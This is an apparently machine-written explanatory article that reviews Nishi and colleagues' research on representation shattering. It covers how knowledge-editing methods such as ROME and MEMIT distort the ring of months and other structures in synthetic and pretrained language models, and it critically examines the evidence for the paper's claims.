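# Kento Nishi and coauthors' tests of representation shattering in pretrained language models

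## What is representation shattering, and what did it predict about real models?

Representation shattering is a proposed explanation for a side effect of knowledge editing. Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one chosen factual prompt, ideally without changing anything else. In practice, edited models also lose unrelated facts and reason worse. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because a model holds related facts in an orderly spatial arrangement, and an edit distorts that arrangement for facts it was not meant to change.

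The paper's six authors are from Harvard, the corporate laboratory NTT Research, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. They first posted it in October 2024 and presented it in July 2025 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Most of the paper concerns a small transformer (the network design behind most language models) that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. A shorter part tests the idea on pretrained models, mainly Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

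Other groups had already documented the side effects of editing. Gupta and coauthors found that edited models forget unrelated facts, Gu and coauthors found that their reasoning suffers, and Cohen and coauthors found that knowledge around the edited fact becomes incoherent. The cause was still an open question, and it is hard to study in an ordinary language model, partly because it is unclear what a perfect edit should do. Nishi and colleagues give the example of editing a model so that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, won the 1998 MVP award. It is unclear whether this edit should also imply that Jordan's team missed the finals that year, or that Miller played for that team. Without an agreed answer, researchers can't separate damage from legitimate consequences. In an artificial world of facts, they know every consequence because they wrote the rules.

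### Rings of months, and how ROME edits a fact

When a language model processes text, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is the token's representation at that layer, and it can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. The representations of related things often form a recognisable shape, which researchers call a manifold. For example, in Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger relative of the model that Nishi and colleagues edited, the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and the days of the week form a ring of their own. Nishi and colleagues visualise such shapes with Isomap, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then draws the points in two or three dimensions, preserving distances along those links as closely as possible.

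The concern about leaving or bending the manifold also appears outside knowledge editing. In *MANCE*, a paper on erasing a concept from a model's representations, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose that if natural representations concentrate on a structured manifold, interventions that stay on it should better preserve whatever else the representations encode.

Most of the synthetic experiments use an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and coauthors published in 2022. ROME treats one component of a transformer layer, the MLP, as a lookup table. The MLP has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming representation into a *key*, and the second, here called $W$, turns the key into a *value* that later layers use. Take the stock example of moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

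1. Run "Eiffel Tower" through the model in many random contexts and average the keys it produces at the chosen layer. Call the average $k^*$.
2. Search by gradient descent for a value $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Rome" if the MLP put it out for this subject. A penalty term discourages values that would change the model's other outputs about the tower.
3. Write the new pair into the weights by replacing $W$ with

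$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

$C$ is the uncentred covariance matrix of the keys, which the editor estimates from a sample of ordinary inputs. The correction is called "rank-one" because it is one column vector times one row vector.

When $\hat{W}$ is multiplied by $k^*$, the correction reduces to $v^* - Wk^*$, so the MLP now returns exactly $v^*$. The correction also shifts the output for any other key $k$ along the same direction, by an amount that depends on how much $k$ overlaps with $k^*$ (after weighting by $C^{-1}$), unless the overlap is zero. So the edit also changes the outputs for subjects with similar keys, and for a given overlap it changes them more when the new value is further from the old one. This makes collateral damage unsurprising, though it doesn't prove that any ring has to break. Nishi and colleagues give a related reason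 to expect such damage, which is that models store many facts in overlapping directions, leaving unrelated facts open to interference.

### The synthetic model

The artificial world contains 2,048 entities, each named by a number. Three cyclic orders, I, II and III, each arrange all the entities in a circle, in a different random sequence. Each order has eight relations, which lead from an entity to the one that is one, two, three or four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. In order I, for instance, the next entity clockwise from 1154 is 567. The three orders together give 24 relations and 49,152 single-relation facts.

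The training text consists of random walks through this world: an entity, a relation (or two in a row), the entity it leads to, another relation, and so on. Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 100 million such sequences to predict the next token. Its vectors have only 24 dimensions, so the 2,048 entities must share directions heavily.

Circles make the facts depend on one another. Two single steps clockwise equal one double step, and a step anticlockwise undoes a step clockwise. Nishi and coauthors could therefore test two kinds of inference as well as direct recall. In logical inference, the model must supply a fact that it never saw in training but whose reverse it did see. In compositional inference, it must chain two relations in a combination that was absent from training. Before any editing, the model did nearly as well on both kinds of inference as on recall, which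 suggests that it had learned the circles rather than just memorised a list.

The representations support the same conclusion, since Isomap shows a ring for each of the 24 relations at the output of the second attention layer. The authors edited the first layer's MLP, which comes before that point, after a test on 100 random prompts showed that it contributed more to the model's answers than the second layer's MLP.

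The three orders also have different roles when a fact is edited. One contains the fact to change, and another supplies facts that the editing method is given to preserve. The third is not used in the edit, so the authors could use it to check for damage to unrelated knowledge. They rotated the orders through these roles and averaged the results.

### The hypothesis and the shattering score

The hypothesis assumes that language models place related entities on a manifold. It claims that editing methods distort this manifold to insert a new fact or alter an old one, and that the distortion grows with the distance on the manifold between the old fact and the new one. For cyclic orders, Nishi and colleagues measure this distance in steps between the old answer and the new, so changing September to July is an edit of distance two. The hypothesis as worded doesn't mention lost accuracy, so the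 further claim that distortion explains the loss of ability needs its own evidence.

To put a number on the distortion, the authors take the Euclidean distance between every pair of entities' representations, before and after the edit, and compute

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_0 \rVert_F}{\lVert D_0 \rVert_F}$$

$D_0$ is the table of distances in the unedited model, and $D_*$ is the same table in the edited model. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of zero means no distance changed.

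A small example shows what the score can and can't detect. Four points spaced equally on a circle of radius 1 are each about 1.41 from their neighbours and 2 from the opposite point. The distance table lists each of the six pairs twice, and its norm is $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.66.

- Enlarge the circle by half. Every distance grows by half, so R = 0.5, although the ring is as perfect as before.
- Swap two neighbouring points instead. Two distances grow from 1.41 to 2 and two shrink from 2 to 1.41. The norm of the change is 1.66, so R = 1.66 / 5.66, or about 0.29.

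The swap gets the lower score, even though one would expect it to hurt a model that relies on the order. Rotating the whole ring gives an R of zero, but later layers might no longer read it correctly. R should therefore be interpreted alongside a picture of the ring.

Raw Isomap drawings of the synthetic rings overlap themselves and are hard to read, so for the edited models Nishi and colleagues drew only the entities that the edited model gives as answers to a set of prompts near the edit. This makes the images clearer, but an edit that spoils the answers also changes which points appear. The score doesn't have this problem because it uses the distances directly. The paper also includes unprocessed drawings, in which the points still visibly flatten and clump as the edit distance grows.

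The units are also somewhat unclear. The formula yields a ratio, as in the example, but Nishi and colleagues never state whether the values in their synthetic results, which run from about 1.8 to 28.7, are ratios or percentages. Percentages seem likelier. If the values were ratios, a score of 28 would mean that typical distances had grown about 28-fold, and even a score of 1.8, which goes with almost no loss of accuracy, would require them to have grown by half or more. Comparisons within the synthetic results are the same either way.

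### What the edits did to the rings

The authors made some corrective edits, using ROME to write in the right answer where the model had got a fact wrong, but accuracy still fell. Direct recall on the order not involved in the edit fell by 21.8 percentage points on average, and compositional inference fell by roughly 30 points on all three orders. Across these edited models, the mean drop in accuracy increased with R, and a straight line in R accounts for about nine tenths of the variation (r² = 0.905).

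That correlation alone doesn't show that shattering causes the drop in accuracy, since a larger change to the weights could both bend the ring and spoil the answers by some other route. NTT Research (2025) nevertheless described shattering as "responsible for this degradation" when it announced the paper. In a lay summary for the conference, Nishi and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that the degree of shattering predicts how far accuracy drops, and offer it as a warning signal for risky edits. The correlation supports this weaker claim, at least for the synthetic model.

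The other edits were counterfactual, replacing a correct answer with a false one. Here the authors could set the distance between the two answers, and they tried one, two, three and four steps. The table gives the results for the order that contained the edited fact. It includes MEMIT because the authors later used it on Llama 3. MEMIT is ROME's successor and can write many facts at once across several layers.

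| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, fall in direct recall (points) | 1.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| ROME, R | 1.80 | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 |
| MEMIT, fall in direct recall (points) | 1.6 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 68.7 |
| MEMIT, R | 1.89 | 8.58 | 9.32 | 8.78 |

An edit that moves the answer to a neighbouring entity does almost nothing, but moving it one step further makes the model lose most of what it knew. Larger distances do little more damage because little knowledge is left to lose. This pattern fits the second half of the hypothesis only loosely. Nishi and colleagues write that the link between distance and shattering holds robustly for all four editing methods they tested. It plainly does from distance 1 to 2, but beyond that only ROME's shattering score keeps rising on the edited order. MEMIT's score falls between distances 3 and 4, although recall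 still worsens a little. The other two methods, AlphaEdit and PMET, are newer. PMET did the least harm of the four but still lowered recall by 54.7 points at distance 4. Its shattering scores at distances 1 to 4 were 1.83, 6.55, 6.44 and 6.41.

The damage also spread beyond the order that contained the edited fact. With ROME, recall on the uninvolved order fell by 1.8, 67.0, 76.1 and 77.9 points, almost the same as on the edited order, and its score at distance 4 was slightly higher (28.68). With MEMIT, the uninvolved order did slightly worse than the edited one, at 70.3 points. This is an extreme, synthetic version of the original puzzle, in which changing one fact also damages knowledge that has no logical connection to it.

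Contradiction between a false fact and the true ones around it is unlikely to fully explain the loss of recall. The corrective edits made the model's facts more consistent with each other, yet they lowered recall by over 20 points, far more than inserting a falsehood one step from the truth did.

At distance 2, ROME's R score is about two and a half times MEMIT's, but its loss of recall is only 9 points greater. A given value of R therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of lost ability, and scores from different methods, let alone different models, aren't on the same scale.

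### What should happen in a pretrained model

If the hypothesis holds for pretrained models, an unedited model should have a ring-shaped representation of some naturally cyclic set, such as the months. Editing can only shatter a structure that already exists. The plots from Llama 3.1 405B made such a ring fairly likely, and Engels and coauthors had earlier found similar structure in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B.

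Editing should then distort the ring, and more so when the false month is further from the true one. The synthetic results don't indicate the distance at which the damage should begin. Four steps on an evenly spaced circle of 2,048 entities cover less than one degree of arc, whereas a single month covers thirty, so there is no obvious reason to expect a threshold at two steps to reappear. It is also unclear how the damage should grow with distance, because the hypothesis as worded implies a steady increase, but the damage to the synthetic model under MEMIT jumped and then plateaued.

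Finally, the model should lose ability as the distortion grows, even on questions unrelated to months, because representation shattering is meant to explain general decline. This is the most demanding prediction, because most of what a large language model can do doesn't depend on the order of the months, whereas every fact in the synthetic model belonged to one of the circles and ran through the same two layers.

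## How was Llama 3 tested, and what happened to its ring of months?

To test the hypothesis on a pretrained model, Nishi and colleagues needed ordinary knowledge that has a cyclic order and that the model already stores as a ring. They chose the months of the year, which also avoid the problem with the Michael Jordan example because the calendar fixes which month comes eight months after January.

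In their experiments on cyclic knowledge, Nishi and coauthors edited only months, although their list of contributions names "days of the week" as the real-world structure that shattered in Llama and in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The paper's only ring of days comes from the unedited Llama 3.1 405B, so the paper has no evidence on what editing does to days of the week.

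### Where the ring of months comes from

The best-known evidence for calendar rings comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Without looking for months in particular, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If a model stores something as a circle, representing it tends to take many dictionary vectors, all pointing in related directions. They therefore grouped the vectors by direction, rebuilt the representations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

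More recent work explains why such circles form. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words appear near each other in text. For two months, this depends almost entirely on the interval between them: January and March keep company about as often as June and August. If one tabulates these frequencies for all pairs of months (corrected for how common each month is), each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns in any table of this kind are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from exactly these statistics, pick up the strongest patterns first. The vector for the month at position $t$ in the calendar is then proportional to

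$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\;\dots\right)$$

with amplitudes $a_1 > a_2 > \dots$ The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year. The later ones add smaller ripples. Karkada and colleagues prove this only for word embeddings, but the predicted shapes closely match those they measured in large language models.

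When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the month embeddings still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). This happened because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August, so the rest of the vocabulary carries enough information to order the months.

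Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar conclusion using an autoencoder that compresses lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. It also arranges the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they accompany, and the presence of "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas". The circle fades once the network has enough dimensions to give each month its own direction. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the symmetry argument from cycles to other symmetries, such as the one relating musical chords, and recovers the circle of months as a special case.

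These three papers make it less surprising that damage to the months could spread, because the ring is part of a larger arrangement that includes much seasonal vocabulary. However, none of the papers involved editing a model, and this explanation does not easily extend to questions about law or chemistry.

### Does the model use the ring?

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Engels and colleagues gave three models calendar problems such as "Four months from January is". They covered every starting month and every offset from one to twelve, and did the same for weekdays with offsets from one to seven.

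| Model | Months correct (of 144) | Weekdays correct (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 143 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 8 |

Random guessing would get about 12 month questions and 7 weekday questions right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. Llama 3 8B's near-perfect score on months is useful for the editing test because the test replaces correct answers. Weekdays would have been a worse choice in this respect.

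Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle of months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They took the representation at the token naming the starting month and fitted a linear map from its five main directions of variation to a circle. They then moved the representation to a different month's position on that circle and replaced the rest of it with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this pushed the answer towards the one for the new month almost as strongly as swapping in the entire representation from a prompt about that month. The same intervention had a clearer effect for weekdays. It stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting month or day to the end of the prompt.

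The authors concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to narrow that claim. (Ekdeep Singh Lubana is a senior author of both this paper and the shattering paper.) Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied where Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later model of the same size, combines the starting month with the offset. Their method finds a small part of the representation that holds one of these ingredients, then copies that part from one prompt into another. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should produce December. At the end of the prompt, such swaps succeeded more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Right after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that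 this MLP combines the month and the offset.

The model uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a month question into an addition problem made it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of their MLP, perform most of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 12.

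The model seems to store the input in the ring at the starting month and express the answer in a second ring at the end of the prompt. The calculation between them doesn't go around a ring of twelve. This somewhat weakens the analogy with the synthetic model, because an edit could spoil calendar arithmetic at the addition step without changing the stored order of the months.

It is also unclear whether these rings are continuous. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B "very early on Monday" lies a little towards Sunday, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they steered the model steadily around the ring from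 an early layer, its behaviour changed in seven jumps. They conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to sit in a circle. Months may differ, but if they behave the same way, counting the steps between months, as Nishi and colleagues do, is a more sensible measure of distance than arc length.

### The edits

Nishi and colleagues took inspiration from the prompts of Engels and coauthors and edited Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions. Their template was "{Month} is followed {offset} months later by the month of", with all twelve months and offsets of eight, nine and ten. That gives 36 prompts. In each, they replaced the correct answer with the month one, two or three places earlier. For January, the edits look like this:

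| Offset from January | True answer | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months | September | August | July | June |
| Nine months | October | September | August | July |
| Ten months | November | October | September | August |

The false answers are consistent with each other. At distance 1, the model should answer as if "eight months later" meant seven months later, "nine" meant eight, and "ten" meant nine. The order of the months stays the same. A model could satisfy all 36 edits by shifting the meanings of three number words, so the content of the edits doesn't require the ring to break. If it does break, the cause is how the editing method writes the new answers into the weights.

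Some edits may have replaced an answer that was already wrong. In 27 of the 36 prompts, the count runs past December, and Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B made most of its mistakes on such questions (it got 82% of month questions right for offsets of up to twelve). Llama 3 8B's score of 143 out of 144 in Engels and coauthors' test suggests that this was a minor problem at most, although they used different wording and did not test the Instruct version.

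### Writing the edits with MEMIT

Nishi and colleagues made these edits with MEMIT rather than ROME because earlier researchers had seen damage most consistently when they applied edits in successive batches. They applied the 36 edits four at a time, so each model went through nine rounds, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. They used a public implementation with its standard settings.

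For each new fact, MEMIT first works out a small change to the model's internal state that would make the false answer more likely. It then spreads the changes for the whole batch across several MLP layers. In each of these layers it adds the following correction to the weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^\top\,(C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys for the facts in the batch, and the columns of $M$ are the values the layer should now return for them. $M - WK$ is therefore the difference between the desired and current outputs. $C$ summarises the keys of existing knowledge, as in ROME.

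This $\Delta$ minimises the error on the new facts plus a penalty for changing the outputs for old keys. For a batch with a single key $k$, the layer's output moves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to its target, where $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$. If $s$ is 4, the output moves 80% of the way. ROME always moves it the whole way, which may be part of why MEMIT distorted the synthetic rings less.

The template puts the month before the offset, which causes a problem if the editor treats the month as the subject of the fact, the natural choice. The key then comes from the word "January", and because Llama processes text from left to right, that key can't reflect whether the offset is eight, nine or ten. The three January edits therefore share practically the same key and partly overwrite one another. This applies equally at all three distances, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them, but it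 could add to the total damage.

### What happened to the ring and to general ability

After the edits, Nishi and colleagues examined the ring by taking the representations of the twelve months at the last token of the input, from the output of layer 19 (of 32). They chose this layer because it was the earliest where they could see a clear ring at that token. They plotted the points with Isomap and used R to quantify the distortion.

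The ring that Nishi and coauthors saw is more likely to be the ring of answers than the ring of starting months, because it first appears at layer 19, just after the point where Llama 3.1 8B does its addition. Engels and coauthors had already found a clear circle at layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, at the token naming the starting month. Feucht and colleagues could detect the ring of answers reliably only from layers 22 to 25, but they used a trained probe on a different model, whereas Nishi and coauthors judged by eye.

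Changing the answers should not by itself distort the ring much, because the edits are meant to shift every answer by the same amount. If every answer moves back by two months, an evenly spaced ring simply rotates, which leaves R at zero. A real ring is not perfectly even, so R would rise a little, but a large increase would mean that the edits had distorted the ring more than the new answers require.

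Nishi and coauthors measured general ability with MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad multiple-choice exam. They ran it with ZeroEval, a testing framework that has the model write out its reasoning before answering. Few of the exam's questions involve the calendar, so it is a suitable test of the prediction that general ability would decline.

As predicted, when the edit distance rose from one to three months, accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell gradually and the ring became more distorted. The authors give the scores only in a figure, so readers can't tell from the text how much ability the model lost.

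The comparison between distances is fairly well controlled, since all three used the same 36 prompts in the same order and batches, and only the false month differed. The decline from one distance to the next therefore can't come from the number of edits, the usual explanation when edited models deteriorate. As with the synthetic correlation, though, larger weight changes could cause both effects if more distant answers require them.

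The gradual decline also matches the hypothesis as worded more closely than the synthetic model's sudden collapse at distance 2 did. But with only three distances, it is hard to tell a steady decline from the start of a plateau. Nishi and colleagues call their work on pretrained models "preliminary experiments" in the abstract, which describes it better than their later statement that the result "demonstrates" that the synthetic findings can generalise.

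## Did the effect appear in other models and in knowledge that is not cyclic?

Nishi and colleagues' hypothesis covers language models in general and related facts of any kind, so they ran two further tests, which they describe in the paper's appendix. They edited the months in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that isn't a transformer, and edited GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, to place cities in the wrong countries. The 2024 versions of the paper also contain a month test on GPT-2, which gave a somewhat different pattern from the Llama 3 test that replaced it.

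### Months in Mamba

Mamba, introduced in 2023, is a state space model. A transformer uses attention to access every earlier token directly, whereas a Mamba model carries forward a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. When a Mamba model completes a prompt such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", it can therefore use only the information about "January" that remains in its state.

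ROME and MEMIT normally edit the weights of an MLP, but a Mamba layer has no separate MLP. They can instead edit the layer's final matrix, which turns an intermediate vector into the output added to the token's representation. The intermediate vector serves as the key and the output as the value, much as in an MLP. Nishi and colleagues followed Sharma and coauthors, who had adapted this kind of editing to Mamba in 2024, and used a public implementation of MEMIT with its standard settings.

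Nishi and coauthors used the same prompts for Mamba 2.8B as for Llama 3 8B. They took the months' representations from the output of layer 38, the earliest layer where they could see a ring at the last token. Mamba has 64 layers and Llama has 32, so layer 38 in Mamba is the same fraction of the way through the model as layer 19 in Llama. This could be a coincidence, since they chose both layers by eye.

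As in Llama, the ring became more distorted at larger edit distances. The authors give the values of R only in a figure and comment only on their direction, so the text doesn't show whether the effect was larger or smaller than in Llama.

This result makes it unlikely that shattering depends on attention or on the particular design of a transformer's MLP. The ring in Mamba is less surprising, because Karkada and colleagues traced such rings to the statistics of ordinary text, which Mamba also learns from. The test used the same editing method, so it can't show whether only methods like MEMIT cause the distortion.

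It is unknown whether Mamba lost ability along with its ring, because Nishi and colleagues didn't score it on MMLU-Redux. Their exam set-up requires written-out reasoning, which is hard to get from Mamba 2.8B because it is not instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions) and simply continues text. They could instead have compared the probabilities it assigns to the four answer letters, or checked how well it predicts ordinary text before and after the edits. The second check would probably be more useful, since a model this small might do little better than guessing on the exam anyway. The Mamba test therefore supports only the claim about geometry, not the one about lost ability.

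Nishi and colleagues count each edit's distance from the correct answer, but the hypothesis concerns the distance between the old fact and the new one as the model stores them. If the correct answer is September but Mamba would have answered May, changing the answer to August moves it by three months, although the authors count the edit as distance one. This hardly matters for Llama 3, which gets almost every such question right. The authors report no comparable check for Mamba. Its ring of months doesn't show that it answers correctly, because GPT-2 has such a ring too and still fails at calendar arithmetic.

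Nishi and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "generally applicable across different model types and architectures". They base this on one transformer and one state space model, both edited with the same method on the twelve months of the year.

### The earlier month test on GPT-2

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, used GPT-2 for its main test on a pretrained model, as did the November version. Nishi and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct in January 2025.

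For GPT-2, Nishi and coauthors used a prompt from Engels and coauthors: "Let's do some calendar math. One months from January is February". A distance-1 edit changed "February" to "March", a distance-2 edit changed it to "April", and so on up to distance 5. They edited the false answers into the model with ROME and plotted its representations of the twelve months with Isomap. The months still formed a ring after edits of up to distance 3, but not after edits of distance 4 or 5.

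Nishi and coauthors also gave the edited models a reasoning task that Gu and coauthors had used to document the side effects of editing. Accuracy declined gradually as the distance grew, with a notable drop at distance 4, where the representations stopped forming a ring.

| | GPT-2 (2024 versions) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (from January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Editing method | ROME | MEMIT |
| Typical question | One month from January | Eight, nine or ten months after January |
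| False answers | Later than the true month | Earlier than the true month |
| Distances | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Ring | Held to 3, apart at 4 and 5 | More distorted as distance rose |
| Test of ability | Reasoning task from Gu and coauthors | MMLU-Redux |
| Accuracy | Gradual decline, notable drop at 4 | Gradual decline |

Both models did worse with more distant answers, but GPT-2 seems to have had a threshold and Llama 3 didn't show one. The set-ups differ in too many ways to say why. Llama 3 might also have a threshold at distance 4 or 5, which the authors didn't test.

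The geometry of a twelve-point ring gives no obvious reason for a break between distances 3 and 4. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two months $d$ steps apart is

$$2\sin(15^\circ \times d)$$

The answer has to move a distance of 0.52, 1.00, 1.41, 1.73 and 1.93 for one to five steps, respectively. Going from one step to two nearly doubles the distance, but going from three to four adds only 22%. If the change to the weights grows in proportion to this distance, and the damage grows with the change to the weights, most of the increase in damage should come early.

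Part of the threshold could come from Isomap, the drawing method. Isomap draws a ring as long as each month's nearest neighbours are still the adjacent months, even if the distances have changed a lot. Once an edit brings two non-adjacent months close enough together, Isomap links them, and the drawing can change shape abruptly. R would show whether the underlying change was gradual, but in discussing GPT-2 the authors describe only how the ring looks. The drop in accuracy at distance 4 doesn't depend on the drawing, so it is better evidence that something changed at that distance.

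A more serious problem is that GPT-2 did no better than guessing when Engels and coauthors tested it with the same wording. If GPT-2 wouldn't have answered "February" before the edit, changing the answer to "April" isn't really an edit of distance two. GPT-2 may do better on one-month questions, which only require the next month in the list, and Nishi and colleagues don't specify which size of GPT-2 they used for the months. Llama 3 was still a much better choice.

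In 2024, Nishi and coauthors concluded that their GPT-2 result showed that the synthetic findings can generalise, and they later drew the same conclusion from Llama 3. They also reported similar results in 2024 for a Mamba model edited with ROME. Their hypothesis allows the same conclusion from different patterns because it requires only that shattering increase with distance. It fits a gradual decline, a break at distance 4 and the synthetic model's collapse at distance 2. It therefore can't be used to predict the distance at which an edit will do too much damage.

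### Cities and countries

Nishi and colleagues also tested for the effect in geography, where cities belong to countries and countries to continents, so the facts form a tree rather than a cycle. Their example has five countries (France, Spain, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom) and the five most populous cities of each. They used ROME to change the answer to the prompt "Paris is a city in the country of" from France to either Spain or the United Kingdom.

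Nishi and coauthors saw no tree or other recognisable shape when they plotted GPT-2 XL's representations of the cities and countries with Isomap. The months form a visible ring before the edit, which can be compared with what is left afterwards. Without such a shape for the cities and countries, the researchers could only measure whether the edit changed the distances between points.

Both edits made the representations of all the cities and countries collapse inward. The United Kingdom edit distorted them more, judging both by eye and by R.

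Nishi and coauthors call both an inward collapse and the breakup of a ring "shattering", but they are different kinds of damage. If all the distances shrink in proportion, each city keeps the same nearest neighbours, as it would on a smaller map of Europe. A ring that breaks up may lose its order altogether. Shrinking could still harm a model if it leaves the cities too close together for later layers that need to tell them apart, but that would need separate evidence.

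ROME's formula doesn't directly explain the collapse either. The correction shifts the edited layer's outputs along a single direction, so it can stretch or squeeze the points along that direction but can't pull them together from all sides. Later layers must therefore be involved. They may contribute by rescaling their input to a standard size before processing it. If the edit adds a large component that all the names share, this rescaling would shrink the differences between them. Nishi and colleagues didn't test this.

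*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes a "Representation Space Collapse Hypothesis", under which a local edit can spread along fragile directions in representation space, interfere with the whole model and eventually ruin its reasoning. This explanation doesn't require related facts to form a ring or a tree, so it might fit the city edits better than the idea of a broken manifold does.

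### Does a more distant country cause more damage?

To test whether distortion grows with distance, Nishi and colleagues measured how far each wrong country is from the correct one in the model's representation space, where Spain is closer to France than the United Kingdom is. They couldn't use distance in the tree because the other four countries are all two steps from France, one up to Europe and one down.

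For each of the 25 cities, they found the closest and the farthest wrong country, applied both edits and divided the R of the farthest by the R of the closest. The average ratio was 1.1483, so the farthest country caused about 15% more distortion. (In 2024 they gave the same figure but called the model simply GPT-2, so the month test may have used GPT-2 XL as well.)

In this test, the distance and the distortion both come from the model's representations, so they are less independent than in the test with months, where the calendar fixes the distance. A country whose representation is far from France's probably requires a larger change to the edited layer's output, and a larger change tends to disturb more distances. The ratio could therefore exceed 1 even if the representations of cities and countries formed no particular shape.

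The 25 cities may also provide far fewer than 25 independent tests, because cities in the same country probably have the same closest and farthest alternatives. If the United Kingdom is far from the other four countries, it could be the farthest alternative for all 20 cities outside it. It is also the only one of the five countries whose name has more than one word, and an edit towards a longer answer might cause more distortion for reasons unrelated to distance.

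The average also doesn't show how many cities followed the rule. If 24 cities had a ratio of exactly 1 and one city had a ratio of 4.71, the average would still be about 1.15. Averaging ratios also biases the result upward. If the farther country causes twice the distortion for one city and half the distortion for another, the two effects are equal and opposite, but the ratios 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. If about half the cities had a ratio of 1.71 and the rest had its inverse, 0.58, the average would be about 1.15 even with no real tendency in either direction. The true ratios may be much less scattered than that, but the authors don't report their spread. Even the number of cities with a ratio above 1 would help.

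Nishi and colleagues call the city results preliminary. They report no accuracy scores for these edits, so it is unknown whether editing GPT-2 XL to place Paris in the United Kingdom made the model worse at anything else.

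## What limits the step from the synthetic model to real ones?

Nishi and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in ways their simplified framework doesn't capture. They call their synthetic experiments "compelling evidence for a causal link" between shattering and lost accuracy, but "do not claim formal proof". They make a stronger claim in the heading over their Llama 3 results, "Representation Shattering Generalizes to LLMs".

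Nishi and coauthors suggest using the synthetic test to judge editing methods, arguing that nobody should readily trust a method at scale if it fails in such a simple setting. But the simple setting is not an easy one, because a model that fits 2,048 entities into 24 dimensions has little room to change one fact without disturbing others. All four methods did severe damage there from distance 2 onwards. A method could fail this test and still do little harm in a model with thousands of dimensions.

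### The four-part account

Nishi and colleagues explain the fragility of editing in four steps:

1. Transformers store facts as key-value pairs in their MLP layers.
2. They store unrelated facts in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.
3. Related entities form manifolds, which help the model combine facts.
4. Editing methods make local changes to the weights that deform these manifolds, including the parts that hold unedited facts.

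For the first step, Nishi and coauthors checked that prompts with the same answer have similar keys and values in the synthetic model, as one would expect of a lookup table. Llama 3 probably doesn't look up months this way. Feucht and colleagues found that its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B, adds the offset to the number of the starting month. MEMIT may therefore have been writing 36 answers into a model that normally calculates them. The city edits fit the first step better, since a model can't calculate which country Paris is in.

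The first two steps already predict some damage to unrelated facts, because overlapping keys interfere with each other with or without a manifold. The manifold is meant to explain why related facts are damaged together and why the distance between the old and new answers matters. General damage after editing therefore doesn't by itself support the third step.

### How the two tests differ

| | Synthetic model | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
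|---|---|---|
| Facts changed in each edited model | 1 | 36, in nine batches |
| Trials at each distance | 25 different edits | One sequence of edits |
| Entities edited directly | 1 of 2,048 | All 12 months |
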